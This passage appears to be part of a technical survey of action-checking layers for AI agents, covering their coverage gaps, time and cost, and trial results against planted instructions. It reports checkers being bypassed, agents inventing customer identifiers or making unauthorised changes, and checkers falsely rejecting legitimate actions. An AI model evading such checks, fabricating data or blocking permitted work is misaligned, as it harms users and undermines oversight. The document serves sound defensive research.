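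Caper's method works for effects that stay inside the container. Restoring a snapshot can undo the deletion of a file but not the sending of an email. With the network off, the report can include an attempt to contact a server but not what the server would have done. The checker therefore still has to predict the effects of a payment or a message. A tool that depends on the date or on chance may also behave differently in a later run. Some commands set up effects that occur only at the next build or restart, and Wu and colleagues instruct the judge to look for these.

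### Facts that change after the check

A correct verdict can become wrong before the action runs. Suppose the balance is $1,340 when the agent looks it up, and the checker approves the transfer to Alice. Before the transfer goes through, the bank pays a $400 bill from the same account. This leaves $940, so the user's condition no longer holds.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) defines it for agents as checking some external state and then acting on an outdated copy of it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies the same problem on a smaller scale, in web pages that change after the agent has chosen what to click, so that the same click has a different effect. A slow checker makes both problems worse because it lengthens the delay before the action runs.

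*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes one remedy. A language model examines the agent's tools in pairs and marks those in which one tool checks something the other relies on. When the agent is about to use such a pair, a monitor stops it and alerts the user, or replaces the two calls with one combined tool. The bank could offer a tool that transfers the money only if the balance is above $1,000 at that moment. The bank's own system has to combine the two steps, since a tool that made the two calls in quick succession would still leave a short gap. Together with rewritten prompts, these measures reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

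Caper avoids the gap for files by keeping the result of the run the judge assessed instead of running the command again. For a web page, the layer can reread the page just before the click and repeat the check if anything relevant has changed.

Harm can also build up over a series of actions that are each permitted, so the checker has to evaluate their combined effect as well as the next action.

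### Which harms the specification covers

A rule check passes anything its rules don't forbid. For example, an agent that fills a report with last year's figures breaks none of auto mode's default rules. Lists of permitted calls, like Progent's, block unlisted tools, but they can still pass a permitted call that doesn't meet the user's needs. If a policy allows the agent to book flights to Oslo on Friday and the user needs to arrive by lunchtime, the check still passes an evening flight.

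Whether an action is harmful sometimes depends on facts that the author of the rules has to supply. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so it may treat an upload to the company's own storage as a leak until the user lists that storage as trusted.

A relevance test like Task Shield's doesn't need a list of harms. If an agent booking a flight starts changing the password for the user's airline account, the test can reject the change without a rule about passwords. But it may also reject useful steps that the user didn't mention, such as checking the calendar for a conflicting appointment. Task Shield wrongly rejected many actions on MisActBench. The test would also miss the evening flight, since booking it serves the request.

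A designer can limit false rejections by letting the agent look things up freely and applying the relevance test only to actions that change something. The layer can also refer an action to the user if no rule forbids it but it seems unrelated to the task.

### When the page has to change first

An action can serve the request, break no rule and still have an unwanted effect because of the state of the page. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a shop that automatically adds a warranty to the basket. Checking out is the right step, but it also buys the warranty. A pre-ticked consent box creates the same problem. If the checker blocks the checkout, the warranty stays in the basket, and the agent can't finish until someone removes it.

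Their system, Veer, removes it. Before each action, Veer predicts the consequences and compares them with what the user's original instruction authorises. Nothing on a web page can extend that authorisation. If Veer predicts an unauthorised consequence, it records three things:

- the part of the page's state that is responsible,
- the state that would be acceptable,
- the progress that it has to preserve, such as the items the user did want.

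Veer then plans all the corrective steps before taking any of them, because trying them out would change the live page. It rereads the page before each step and compares the result with the plan afterwards. In one test, the user wanted the description of a laptop, and the agent was about to accept the shop's cookies. Veer opened the cookie settings, found that this alone had not solved the problem, and then declined the cookies. The agent then copied the description.

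An experiment on 88 tasks shows why correction matters. Each task contained one dark pattern, a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

| Version | Task completed | Unwanted outcome occurred | Completed without unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 80.7% | 29.5% | 60.2% |
| Veer, blocking instead of correcting | 51.1% | 11.4% | 50.0% |
| Veer | 86.4% | 4.5% | 85.2% |

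Blocking reduced unwanted outcomes, but it stopped so many tasks that fewer ended well than with no defence. An agent might do better if each rejection included the exact setting to change. The checker would still have to identify that setting, which is much of what Veer does. Some corrections also take several steps, such as switching off an option and then saving the settings. When Veer could take only one step before returning control to the agent, 61.4% of the tasks ended well.

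Veer can correct only what the page reveals, so it can't remove a fee that exists only on the shop's server. Several dark patterns at once are also harder to handle, and an unwanted outcome still occurred in 14.7% of 68 such tasks. Because Veer acts on the user's behalf, its mistakes can change an account, whereas a mistaken rejection only delays or stops the agent. Of its 42 corrective actions on the 88 tasks, 32 switched something off or declined it. It would be a sensible precaution to limit a corrective layer to switching things off, declining them and saving the result.

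### Auditing coverage

These questions can help a designer find gaps before putting a checker into use:

1. By which routes can the agent change anything, and does each route pass through the checker?
2. What triggers a check, and how much does each check cover?
3. Which effects depend on something that the checker can't observe?
4. Which facts could change between the check and the action?
5. What is the worst that each tool could do, and which rule or test would stop it?
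6. What could a series of permitted actions add up to?

Suppose an email agent has four tools: `search`, `read`, `send` and `delete`. The user writes, "Send Priya the final budget and delete my old drafts of it." The specification allows the agent to send messages only to Priya's address and to delete only drafts with "budget" in the subject line. The designer has chosen to check calls to `send` and `delete`, but not calls to `search` and `read`.

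| Tool | Checked | Effects that are hard to predict | Harm that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search` | No | None | None likely |
| `read` | No | It may mark a message as read or send a read receipt | The user overlooks a message that no longer looks new |
| `send` | Yes | Priya's account may forward the message to someone else | The agent attaches last month's budget |
| `delete` | Yes | The draft may go to a bin or disappear permanently | The draft contains notes that exist nowhere else |

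The audit shows that `read`, which the designer treated as harmless, can change something. The simplest solution is a version of the tool that leaves messages unread and sends no receipts. For `send`, the checker needs the identity of the file the agent is attaching, and if two files could be the final budget, the layer should prompt the user to choose. For `delete`, the developers can have the tool move drafts to a bin, which also protects the user when the checker misses a bad deletion.

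The drafts may also change after the agent has searched the folder. For example, the user might add a paragraph to one on a phone. To prevent the agent from deleting the new text, `delete` could require the time of the draft's last edit and fail if that time has changed. A limit on the number of deletions per task would catch an agent that interpreted "old" too broadly.

The share of actions checked would not have revealed these gaps. If the agent makes 30 searches and reads, sends one message and deletes four drafts, the checker receives only 5 of 35 actions, or 14%, which would be enough if `read` really changed nothing. If the developers later add a tool that creates forwarding rules and forget to connect it to the checker, the share would hardly change, but a single unchecked call could affect every future message.

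The designer should therefore repeat the audit whenever the tools or the connection to the model change. A practical test is to make two harmless calls with each tool that should be checked, one with streaming on and one with it off, and look for a verdict on each call in the log. A call with no verdict bypassed the checker.

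## What the check costs in time and money

Connecting more tools to the checker closes gaps, but every extra check delays the agent and, if a language model does the checking, costs money. The time *T* that a checking layer adds to a task has three parts:

*T* = *S* + *nc* + *r*(*a* + *c*).

*S* is the time the layer takes to write the specification, *n* is the number of actions the agent proposes before any retries, and *c* is the time per check. *r* is the number of regenerated actions, each of which takes the agent time *a* to produce and needs another check. The same formula gives the cost in money if prices replace the times.

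With a logic checker, *c* is tiny, so most of the cost comes from *S* and from regenerating actions. A judge model that works directly from the user's instruction has no *S*, but *nc* grows with every action.

Suppose that writing the specification takes 20 seconds, each rule check takes 0.01 seconds, and each judge check takes 7 seconds. If retries cause the same delay with both checkers, rules take less total time over *n* actions when 20 + 0.01*n* < 7*n*, which is true from the third action on. If each judge check took only 0.6 seconds, rules would be faster only from the 34th action on.

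| Actions in the task | Rules | Judge, 7 s per check | Judge, 0.6 s per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0 s | 14 s | 1.2 s |
| 10 | 20.1 s | 70 s | 6 s |
| 50 | 20.5 s | 350 s | 30 s |

The formula leaves out work that people do in advance, such as annotating an app for VeriSafe Agent.

### What rules cost

RefineAct raised the average time per task from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds, a 60% increase. Batole and colleagues attribute most of the increase to translating the instruction and drawing up the plan, which happen once per task. They don't give separate times for these steps and for retries, which also contribute to the increase.

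Retries also seem to add time. In the log of verdicts, RefineAct approved an average of 5.4 proposals per task and rejected 2.1. If the agent without a checker also took about 5.4 steps, then each step took about 6 seconds, and the 2.1 rejected proposals could account for up to 13 of the 20 added seconds. The true figure is probably lower, because part of each step was spent simulating the tool's response, which a rejected proposal doesn't need.

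The 53.8 seconds don't include time spent waiting for a person. RefineAct required confirmation an average of 1.6 times per task and inserted the approval automatically. If a real user took ten seconds to answer each request, the average task would take another 16 seconds.

VeriSafe Agent's overhead stayed nearly constant as tasks grew longer. It rose slightly because longer tasks tend to have more complicated instructions, which produce longer specifications. When a language model reviewed every action instead, the overhead grew in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and colleagues found that this reviewer roughly doubled the total cost. With GPT-4o, a task of more than ten steps could cost over a dollar even without a reviewer.

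*StateMirror* (2026) compares the speed of a program with that of judge models. The program looks for tool calls that a coding agent has hallucinated by comparing them with the files in the workspace. Its median check took 1.5 milliseconds, though one in twenty took more than 0.3 seconds. The judge models took a median of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action and used between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens. Looking for hallucinated calls is a narrower task than checking whether an action matches the user's intent, so the program's speed doesn't show how much of an intent check rules could replace.

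### What judge models cost

In live runs, DeAction's check took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step. Without the check, the step would have taken 20.9 seconds, so the check made it about a third longer. Over 15 steps, the checks would take 108 seconds.

The number of checks can matter more than the speed of each one. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that supervises coding agents through system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The system consulted its judge 7.8 times per task, which raised the average time from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. An earlier system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls per task and added 356% to the time and 364% to the cost. These figures imply that each AgentSentinel call added about 3.4 seconds, compared with about 6 for AgentBouncer, but AgentSentinel made about eight times as many calls.

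Guard models built for this job can be much faster. The one in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per check. With 4.2 checks per task, it added 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time.

A slow check isn't necessarily an expensive one. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a checker for airline customer-service agents that examines only calls that change data. These are the average additions per task, including the extra conversation after a block:

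| Model | Added time | Added cost | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 13.0 s | 1.1 cents | 21% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 19.1 s | 1.6 cents | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 s | 0.7 cents | 7% |

The slowest model added the least to the bill.

A judge's cost per check is constant only if its input stays the same length. If every check included the task's history, and each past step added a screenshot of 1,000 tokens, the judge would process 1.2 million tokens of history over 50 steps, because it would reread the earlier screenshots at every check. With DeAction's summaries of about 41 tokens, the total would be 50,000. At the price Ning and colleagues give for GPT-5.1, $1.25 per million input tokens, the history would cost about $1.53 with screenshots and 6 cents with summaries.

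Retries lengthen the history as well. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), adding a planner and a verifier to an agent multiplied model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 but tokens by 2.0 to 2.8. With one small model, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens used at least 355,000 each, because the agent went through long cycles of blocking and revision.

### False rejections take time too

When the checker blocks a good action, the agent has to propose another, and the checker has to judge that one too. Suppose the agent takes 10 seconds to propose an action, the checker takes 7 seconds to judge it, and the system allows up to two retries per step. If the agent keeps proposing good actions and the checker wrongly rejects each with probability *f*, the average number of retries per step is *f* + *f*². At *f* = 5%, false rejections add an average of 0.9 seconds per step. At 40%, they add 9.5 seconds, which is more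 than the original check took.

In live runs, Ning and colleagues found that Task Shield and InferAct caused much longer delays than DeAction because they flagged so many actions and set off repeated corrections.

False rejections can also take up a person's time. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Reaching twenty blocks would take about 5,000 good calls at the 0.4% false rejection rate Anthropic measured on its employees' tool calls, and about 63 at the 32% rate Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous tasks.

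### Ways to reduce the delay

DeAction and auto mode both use a fast first stage to avoid lengthy reasoning about obvious cases. Ning and colleagues timed DeAction's two stages separately and together on their sample of 566 actions:

| Configuration | Bad actions caught | Good actions blocked | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 86.7% | 27% | 4.2 s |
| Systematic analysis only | 75.1% | 9% | 13.1 s |
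| Both stages | 75.1% | 10% | 11.3 s |

Adding the fast check saved only 1.8 seconds, because more than half the actions in this sample went through both stages. If the fast check takes *t*₁ seconds, the second-stage analysis takes *t*₂, and a share *p* of actions passes the fast check, the average time is *t*₁ + (1 − *p*)*t*₂. The fast check therefore saves time only if *p* is greater than *t*₁/*t*₂, which is 32% here. At *p* = 90%, the average would fall to 5.5 seconds.

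In the live runs, which used a different model, 45% of actions passed the fast check, in an average of 3.2 seconds. The pass rate was 48% on ordinary tasks and 37% on tasks with planted instructions, so the fast check saves less time when the agent is under attack.

The first stage can work without a language model. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first compares an action with patterns from the agent's earlier legitimate runs, then checks sensitive arguments against a list of known values. The system sends only the cases that remain undecided to a judge model. This suits an agent that does one kind of job repeatedly, but a new agent has no earlier runs to draw patterns from.

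Shorter answers also save time. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a guard model took 1.57 seconds per step and produced 78 tokens on average, containing its verdict, a reason and sometimes a question for the user. Llama Guard took 0.15 seconds to produce about three tokens, but its verdict of just "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't help the agent revise a rejected action.

A designer can save money by using a smaller model for the routine parts of the check. When Ning and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for DeAction's fast check and its summaries, the cost per step fell by 65%, from 1.07 to 0.37 cents, while the share of bad actions caught fell only from 75.1% to 73.8%. Using the small model for the systematic analysis instead cut the cost by 51% but lowered the share caught to 65.7%. They don't report how much time the smaller model saved.

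The cheaper version may be somewhat weaker against attacks. In live tests on 50 tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 8% of the time against each of three agents using the cheaper version, compared with 2% to 6% with the full version. The difference is only one to three tasks per agent.

A model writes DeAction's summaries while the agent works, so they don't delay the check, but they cost about 0.3 cents per step with GPT-5.1. If an agent produced its next action before the summary was ready, the checker would have to wait or judge it without the latest change.

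Exempting harmless tools, as auto mode does for file reads and most project edits, saves all the time and money that checking them would take, but their actions then run unchecked.

Auto mode's two stages use the same input except for the final instruction, so caching lets the second stage reuse almost all the processing from the first. This limits the designer's choices, because using a different model for the second stage, or adding information early in its input, would make most of the cached processing useless.

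A layer can also store specifications. If a company gives its agent the same instruction every morning, the layer can translate it once and reduce *S* to almost nothing on later days. But a mistake in the stored specification would recur every day, and details such as dates would need updating.

### Who pays for auto mode's checks

Users of Claude Code, a deployed agent, have seen both the delay and the financial cost of these checks. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, a separate request sends part of the conversation and the proposed action to a classifier, which adds a round trip to the server before the action can run. Most of this overhead comes from shell commands and network operations.

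In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these requests. It described the overhead as "a small number of extra tokens per tool call" but gave no figure in seconds. Business customers on other plans still paid at first. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a change on 19 September made review on Anthropic's servers the default for them too and ended the extra charge.

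With this arrangement, the server checks actions as part of the model requests the session already makes, so Claude Code doesn't need to send separate ones. The check still uses computing power, but the customer no longer pays for it. If a company's gateway strips out the request for review, Claude Code goes back to separate classifier requests, which Anthropic may charge for.

Claude Code also denies an action if the server's check times out or the response ends before the verdict arrives. This is safer when the action is a deletion, but a slow connection can block good actions even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

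### Which figures carry over to newer models

The measurements above come from models of very different ages. RefineAct used GPT-4o-mini and o1, VeriSafe Agent used GPT-4o, and DeAction's live runs used GPT-5.1 Instant. Newer models have replaced all of these. The choice of model alone changed PolicyGuard's delay by a factor of more than three, and server load and the length of the judge's answer also affect the time.

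Percentage overheads don't apply reliably to other agents either, because agents also get faster. The agent in the Safety Sentry experiment, based on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step. Even the 1.57-second guard added 42% to that, and a check as slow as DeAction's would have taken almost twice as long as the step. The tasks also differed: one agent called tools and the other had to interpret screenshots.

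The way costs grow with task length is more durable. A layer that uses rules writes one specification per task, whichever model writes it, while a judge has to assess every action that isn't exempt. With faster judges, a task needs more actions before rules become cheaper, but agents are also taking on longer tasks. The layer may have to revise its specification during a long task, as Progent does, and each revision that needs a language model adds to the cost of the rules.

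An organisation can measure current values of *S*, *n*, *c* and *a* in a trial run without enforcement, but it can measure *r* only once it enforces some rejections.

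## Whether whole tasks go better with the check

A checker that rarely misjudges single actions can still leave the user worse off, because a rejection changes what the agent does next. The agent then works from a different history, proposes different actions and may reach states the original run didn't. It may give up after a correct rejection, while a false rejection may do no harm if the agent finds another way to do the task. Testing the checker on recorded actions can't measure these effects, because everything later in the recording depends on the action having run. Measuring them requires running whole tasks with and without the check and comparing the outcomes.

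InferAct shows how far the two measurements can diverge. When Ning and colleagues ran it live with GPT-5.1 Instant as the judge, the agent completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 39.0% without any defence. With the same judge, InferAct blocked about 65% of the good actions in MisActBench, which should have made it nearly unusable.

### RefineAct's trial on simulated tools

Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark with 36 sets of tools, including Gmail, Dropbox, a bank and a terminal. A language model simulates the tools' responses, and GPT-4o scores the record of each run. A task counts as a failure if the agent commits a safety violation. Helpfulness, scored from 0 to 3, measures how well the agent completed the task.

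| Domain | Tasks | Failures, no check | Failures, RefineAct | Helpfulness, no check | Helpfulness, RefineAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 31 | 88% | 40% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Communication | 17 | 77% | 30% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Data management | 41 | 61% | 30% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Finance | 30 | 74% | 47% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Home devices and robots | 25 | 84% | 48% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| All | 144 | 77% | 39% | 1.0 | 1.9 |

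The differences are too large to be due to chance. It is much less clear what caused them. RefineAct's log of 1,081 proposals gives some clues:

| Verdict | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 548 | 50.7% |
| Revision Required | 292 | 27.0% |
| Approved with Constraints | 231 | 21.4% |
| Action Rejected | 10 | 0.9% |

Batole and colleagues credit the large improvement in software development to patterns that block destructive terminal commands. But going by the percentages for that domain, RefineAct rejected only about five proposals outright, while the number of failed tasks fell by about 15. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as the 39 proposals that RefineAct sent back for revision or the 71 that it approved subject to the user's confirmation.

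Those confirmations are a problem for the whole trial. No user was present, so RefineAct wrote the approval into the record itself, 231 times. When GPT-4o scored the record, it may have treated a risky action as authorised because an approval preceded it. A real user would presumably have refused some of these requests. It is unclear from the results by domain how much this matters. Development had the most approvals per task (2.3) and the largest fall in failures, but communication had the fewest (1.2) and improved almost as much.

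The paper also gives two accounts of which model ran the agent. In its description of the implementation, the agent ran on o1, a reasoning model, but in its evaluation, the agent ran on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, both with and without RefineAct. If only the agent with RefineAct used o1, the comparison is of little use. Even if both agents used GPT-4o-mini, o1 wrote RefineAct's plan, and the feedback passed parts of that plan to the weaker model, so some of the gain in helpfulness may come from a better planner's advice.

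The trial compared RefineAct only with an agent that had no check. Batole and colleagues discuss safety prompts and AgentSpec's rules as alternatives but tested neither, and they didn't test any part of RefineAct separately. They also don't report whether people agreed with GPT-4o's scores. The trial is reasonable evidence that RefineAct as a whole improved the scores on this benchmark, but it doesn't establish that checking actions was responsible.

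### DeAction's live tests

Ning and colleagues tested DeAction on working software and used programs to check the outcome of each task. The tasks were 50 with planted instructions from the RedTeamCUA benchmark, and ordinary desktop tasks from OSWorld. GPT-5.1 Instant was the judge. They compared other defences on only one agent, the open-weight OpenCUA-72B, because of the cost.

| Agent | Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
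|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 60% | 44% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeAction | 6% | 76% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | None | 42% | 82% | 26.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | DeAction | 4% | 84% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | None | 32% | 48% | 39.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | Warning in the prompt | 24% | 52% | 38.3% |
| OpenCUA-72B | PromptArmor | 26% | 44% | 35.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | Task Shield | 22% | 58% | 36.6% |
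| OpenCUA-72B | InferAct | 22% | 70% | 36.5% |
| OpenCUA-72B | DeAction | 2% | 60% | 39.6% |

With the check, successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 30 to 3 out of 50. None of the other defences prevented more than about a third of the attacks that succeeded against OpenCUA-72B, though some of them were at a disadvantage. PromptArmor normally removes planted instructions from text, but it can't remove them from a screenshot, so here it only warned the agent. Task Shield ran without the part that checks what tools return.

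An agent can complete the user's task and carry out the attack in the same run, so the two percentages may overlap. If the agent completes a share *U* of the tasks and the attack succeeds in a share *A*, the share completed without a successful attack is at least *U* − *A* and at most the smaller of *U* and 1 − *A*. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this share is between 0% and 40% without DeAction and between 70% and 76% with it. The range rises from 40–58% to 80–84% for OpenAI's agent and from 16–48% to 58–60% for OpenCUA-72B. Each range with DeAction is entirely above the range without it, so DeAction improved this measure for all three agents. The range for InferAct is 48–70%, so these figures don't show whether it or DeAction did better.

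On ordinary tasks, scores changed by −2.2, +4.7 and +0.6 percentage points. OSWorld has about 360 tasks, so two runs of the same agent could differ by six or seven points by chance. Ning and colleagues also took the no-defence scores from OSWorld's public leaderboard instead of running those agents, so small differences in set-up could also have affected the results. When they repeated the test with a cheaper version of DeAction, the gain for OpenAI's agent shrank from 4.7 points to 1.1. These tests are not good evidence that DeAction makes ordinary tasks go better or much worse.

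The attack figures come from unusually dangerous tasks, because Ning and colleagues chose the 50 where attacks had most often succeeded in earlier tests. A user who rarely encounters planted instructions would benefit much less.

### Does checking improve both safety and helpfulness?

Batole and colleagues say their results challenge the common assumption that safety mechanisms make agents less useful. That depends on whether the blocked actions would have helped complete the task. An agent that obeys a planted instruction harms the user and wastes steps, so stopping it can improve both safety and usefulness, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But sometimes the forbidden action is a shortcut. If an agent tries to change a customer's order without verifying the customer's identity, blocking the change prevents a violation but also removes the agent's route to finishing the task.

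*The Verifier Tax* contains many shortcuts of this kind. It covers 2,970 runs of airline and retail customer-service tasks with two small open-weight models, and counts a success as safe only if the agent broke no rule on the way. These are the results for the agent alone and with a planner and a verifier that knew the company's policy:

| Model and domain | All successes, alone | All successes, verified | Safe successes, alone | Safe successes, verified |
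|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The layer barely changed how many tasks succeeded, and nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes still broke a rule. Most of its violations involved made-up identifiers. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

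According to the paper, the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations. That is hard to reconcile with the table, because the agent used up its retries and got a rejected action through in fewer than 1.5% of the verified runs. The verifier and the script that labelled the violations probably counted different things as violations. More retries would not have helped much, because in the runs that reached the limit, the verifier gave the same reason for rejection all three times.

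These models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are little evidence of how well a strong agent would recover. But they are a reason to be careful with averages. RefineAct's trial reports safety failures and helpfulness separately, so it is unclear how many tasks were both safe and complete. Both averages can improve even if the safety gains and the helpfulness gains come from different tasks.

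A restriction can also block actions the task needs. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched the built-in protections of six coding tools on and off, with every tool running the same model, GLM-5.2. Cutting off network access reduced successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but task completion fell by 24.5 percentage points. Blocking a list of dangerous commands also reduced successful attacks, and task completion rose slightly. Unlike these fixed restrictions, an intent check could in principle allow network access when the task needs it, which would avoid much of the drop in task completion.

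The evidence supports a narrower claim than Batole and colleagues make. A check can improve both safety and task completion when bad actions lead the agent away from its task and the agent can recover. For ordinary work, the best-supported result is that a check with few false rejections leaves completion about the same.

### Results from deployed use

Anthropic has published comparisons of Claude Code's auto mode with manual approval by users. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

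This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of harmful ones would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans propose about 25% more code changes. But it didn't assign users to the two modes at random, and the most active developers may have switched first. Vorwerck (2026) adds in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, one engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The engineer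 goes back to approving actions by hand when the agent reviews colleagues' code. These are benefits of replacing a person with a checker, so they don't show how an agent with a checker compares with one that has none.

One commissioned test does make that comparison. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the check | With the check |
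|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

No attack succeeded in auto mode, a result Anthropic emphasises, but only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded against its models without any check, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The result for Codex is better evidence for checking, because its reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and an attacker who tuned them against the checker might do better. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the users' tasks the agents completed.

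Developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) preferred auto mode to constant requests for approval but wanted more independent confirmation of the results against attacks. Later in August, Willison reported that a security researcher had found an attack that he said got past auto mode 80% of the time, and that in a few cases auto mode had stopped the agent from halting the harmful code.

### Blocking, the plan and extra attempts

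A checking layer can change the outcome of a task by blocking bad actions, giving the agent a plan or a clearer statement of the task, and letting it retry a step. RefineAct does all three. Its check on final answers also keeps the agent working when it would otherwise have stopped, which could raise helpfulness even if no action was dangerous.

The closest thing to a test of blocking and feedback separately comes from Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*. Their logic checker enforces a company's rules for customer service, which a language model drafted and people corrected. Five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions:

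| Condition | Tasks completed | Runs in which a judge model found a broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.7% | 9.7% |
| Rejection without a reason | 68.9% | 5.6% |
| Rejection with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% | 6.5% |

The agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal rules forbade without the check, and none with it. Blocking alone lowered task completion by 3.8 percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.007). Adding feedback recovered about half of this loss, but that improvement could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). The evidence that feedback helped with individual steps is firmer. With feedback, the share of rejected actions that the agent later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

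The largest model completed 71.2% of tasks with feedback and 75.9% without it. Sankar and colleagues looked at the 43 tasks that it completed only without feedback. In 35 of them, the agent in the feedback condition had never received a rejection, so the failure came from variation between runs, not from feedback. Differences of a few points in other trials may also come from such variation.

A clear specification can have a much larger effect than either blocking or feedback. Yang and colleagues added their statements of scope, described earlier, to the requests for 128 operations tasks, and had three coding agents do the tasks again from the beginning:

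| Agent | Correct final state, original request | Correct final state, scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 25% | 94% |
| Codex | 34% | 99% |
| Qwen Code | 21% | 49% |

With the original requests, 13, 54 and 24 of the 128 tasks respectively had ended with unauthorised changes. With the scope stated, none did. The checkers were running, but the agents proposed no unauthorised changes for them to stop. So if an experiment gives a specification to both the agent and the checker, researchers could credit the checker with an improvement that came entirely from the agent's better instructions.

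The check is still useful because real requests are rarely as complete as these statements, and an agent can break even a clear instruction, as Lemkin found. In the procurement experiment described at the beginning, a gate prevented errors that explicit directives had not.

The effect of extra attempts is harder to isolate. In the pilot study of *VReAct*, described earlier, the verified agent also had a simple guard that stopped it from running the same action twice. *VReAct* acknowledges that this guard alone may explain the verified agent's much better results, since the unverified agent had failed by repeating itself.

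*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) tested a planning system for machines by removing one part at a time. Success fell most when the system could no longer replan after a failure, and second most when it could replan but received only simple feedback. Removing the early checks had a smaller effect, though it still lowered success by 14.3 percentage points with GPT-5. Control software is very different from an assistant that sends email, but removing one part at a time would also work for testing an agent's checking layer.

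### A trial that could separate the effects

A fair trial would treat the agent's proposals in four ways:

| Treatment | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Every proposal runs | |
| The layer rejects proposals at random, without a reason | The effect of having to try again |
| The checker rejects proposals, without a reason | The value of rejecting the right ones |
| The checker rejects proposals, with a reason | The value of feedback |

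The random rejections should be as frequent as the checker's, both overall and for each kind of action. Otherwise the agent would get more second attempts under one treatment than under another. Every run should also have the same limit on proposals, say 40, including those the layer rejects.

The experimenters would run each treatment twice, once with the plan in the agent's prompt and once with the plan hidden, which makes eight versions. They should write each task's plan in advance and use the same plan in all eight, so that no version benefits from a better plan. When the plan is hidden, the feedback should name only the condition that failed. For example, "The balance is not known" is acceptable, but "call `check_balance` first" gives away a step of the plan.

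If the layer asks for confirmation, a simulated user with fixed wishes should answer, and should be able to refuse. The agent should be able to put questions to the same user in every version, because an agent without a checker might also have asked about the risky transfer if someone had been there to answer.

Programs should score both the final state and the log of executed actions, since an agent can delete data and restore it before the end. Any person or model that helps with the scoring should receive a record without the verdicts, feedback or approvals. *OSGuard* (2026) sensibly ends the run and counts the task as a failure when the agent uses up its retries without an approved action. The main result should be the share of tasks completed without a violation. The experimenters should report ordinary tasks and tasks with planted instructions separately, because a large gain on the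 second group could hide a loss on the first.

Such a trial needs about 1,500 independent runs on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in task success from 40% to 45%. If the experimenters combine the runs with the plan shown and those with it hidden, they need only 750 runs of each version, or 6,000 in all. Sankar and colleagues ran about 4,200 on their customer-service tasks, so this is feasible. But combining the runs works only if the check helps about equally with and without the plan. The reruns by Yang and colleagues suggest that it may not, because a well-instructed agent leaves the checker little to correct. Reliably measuring how much the plan changes the check's benefit would take several times as many runs.
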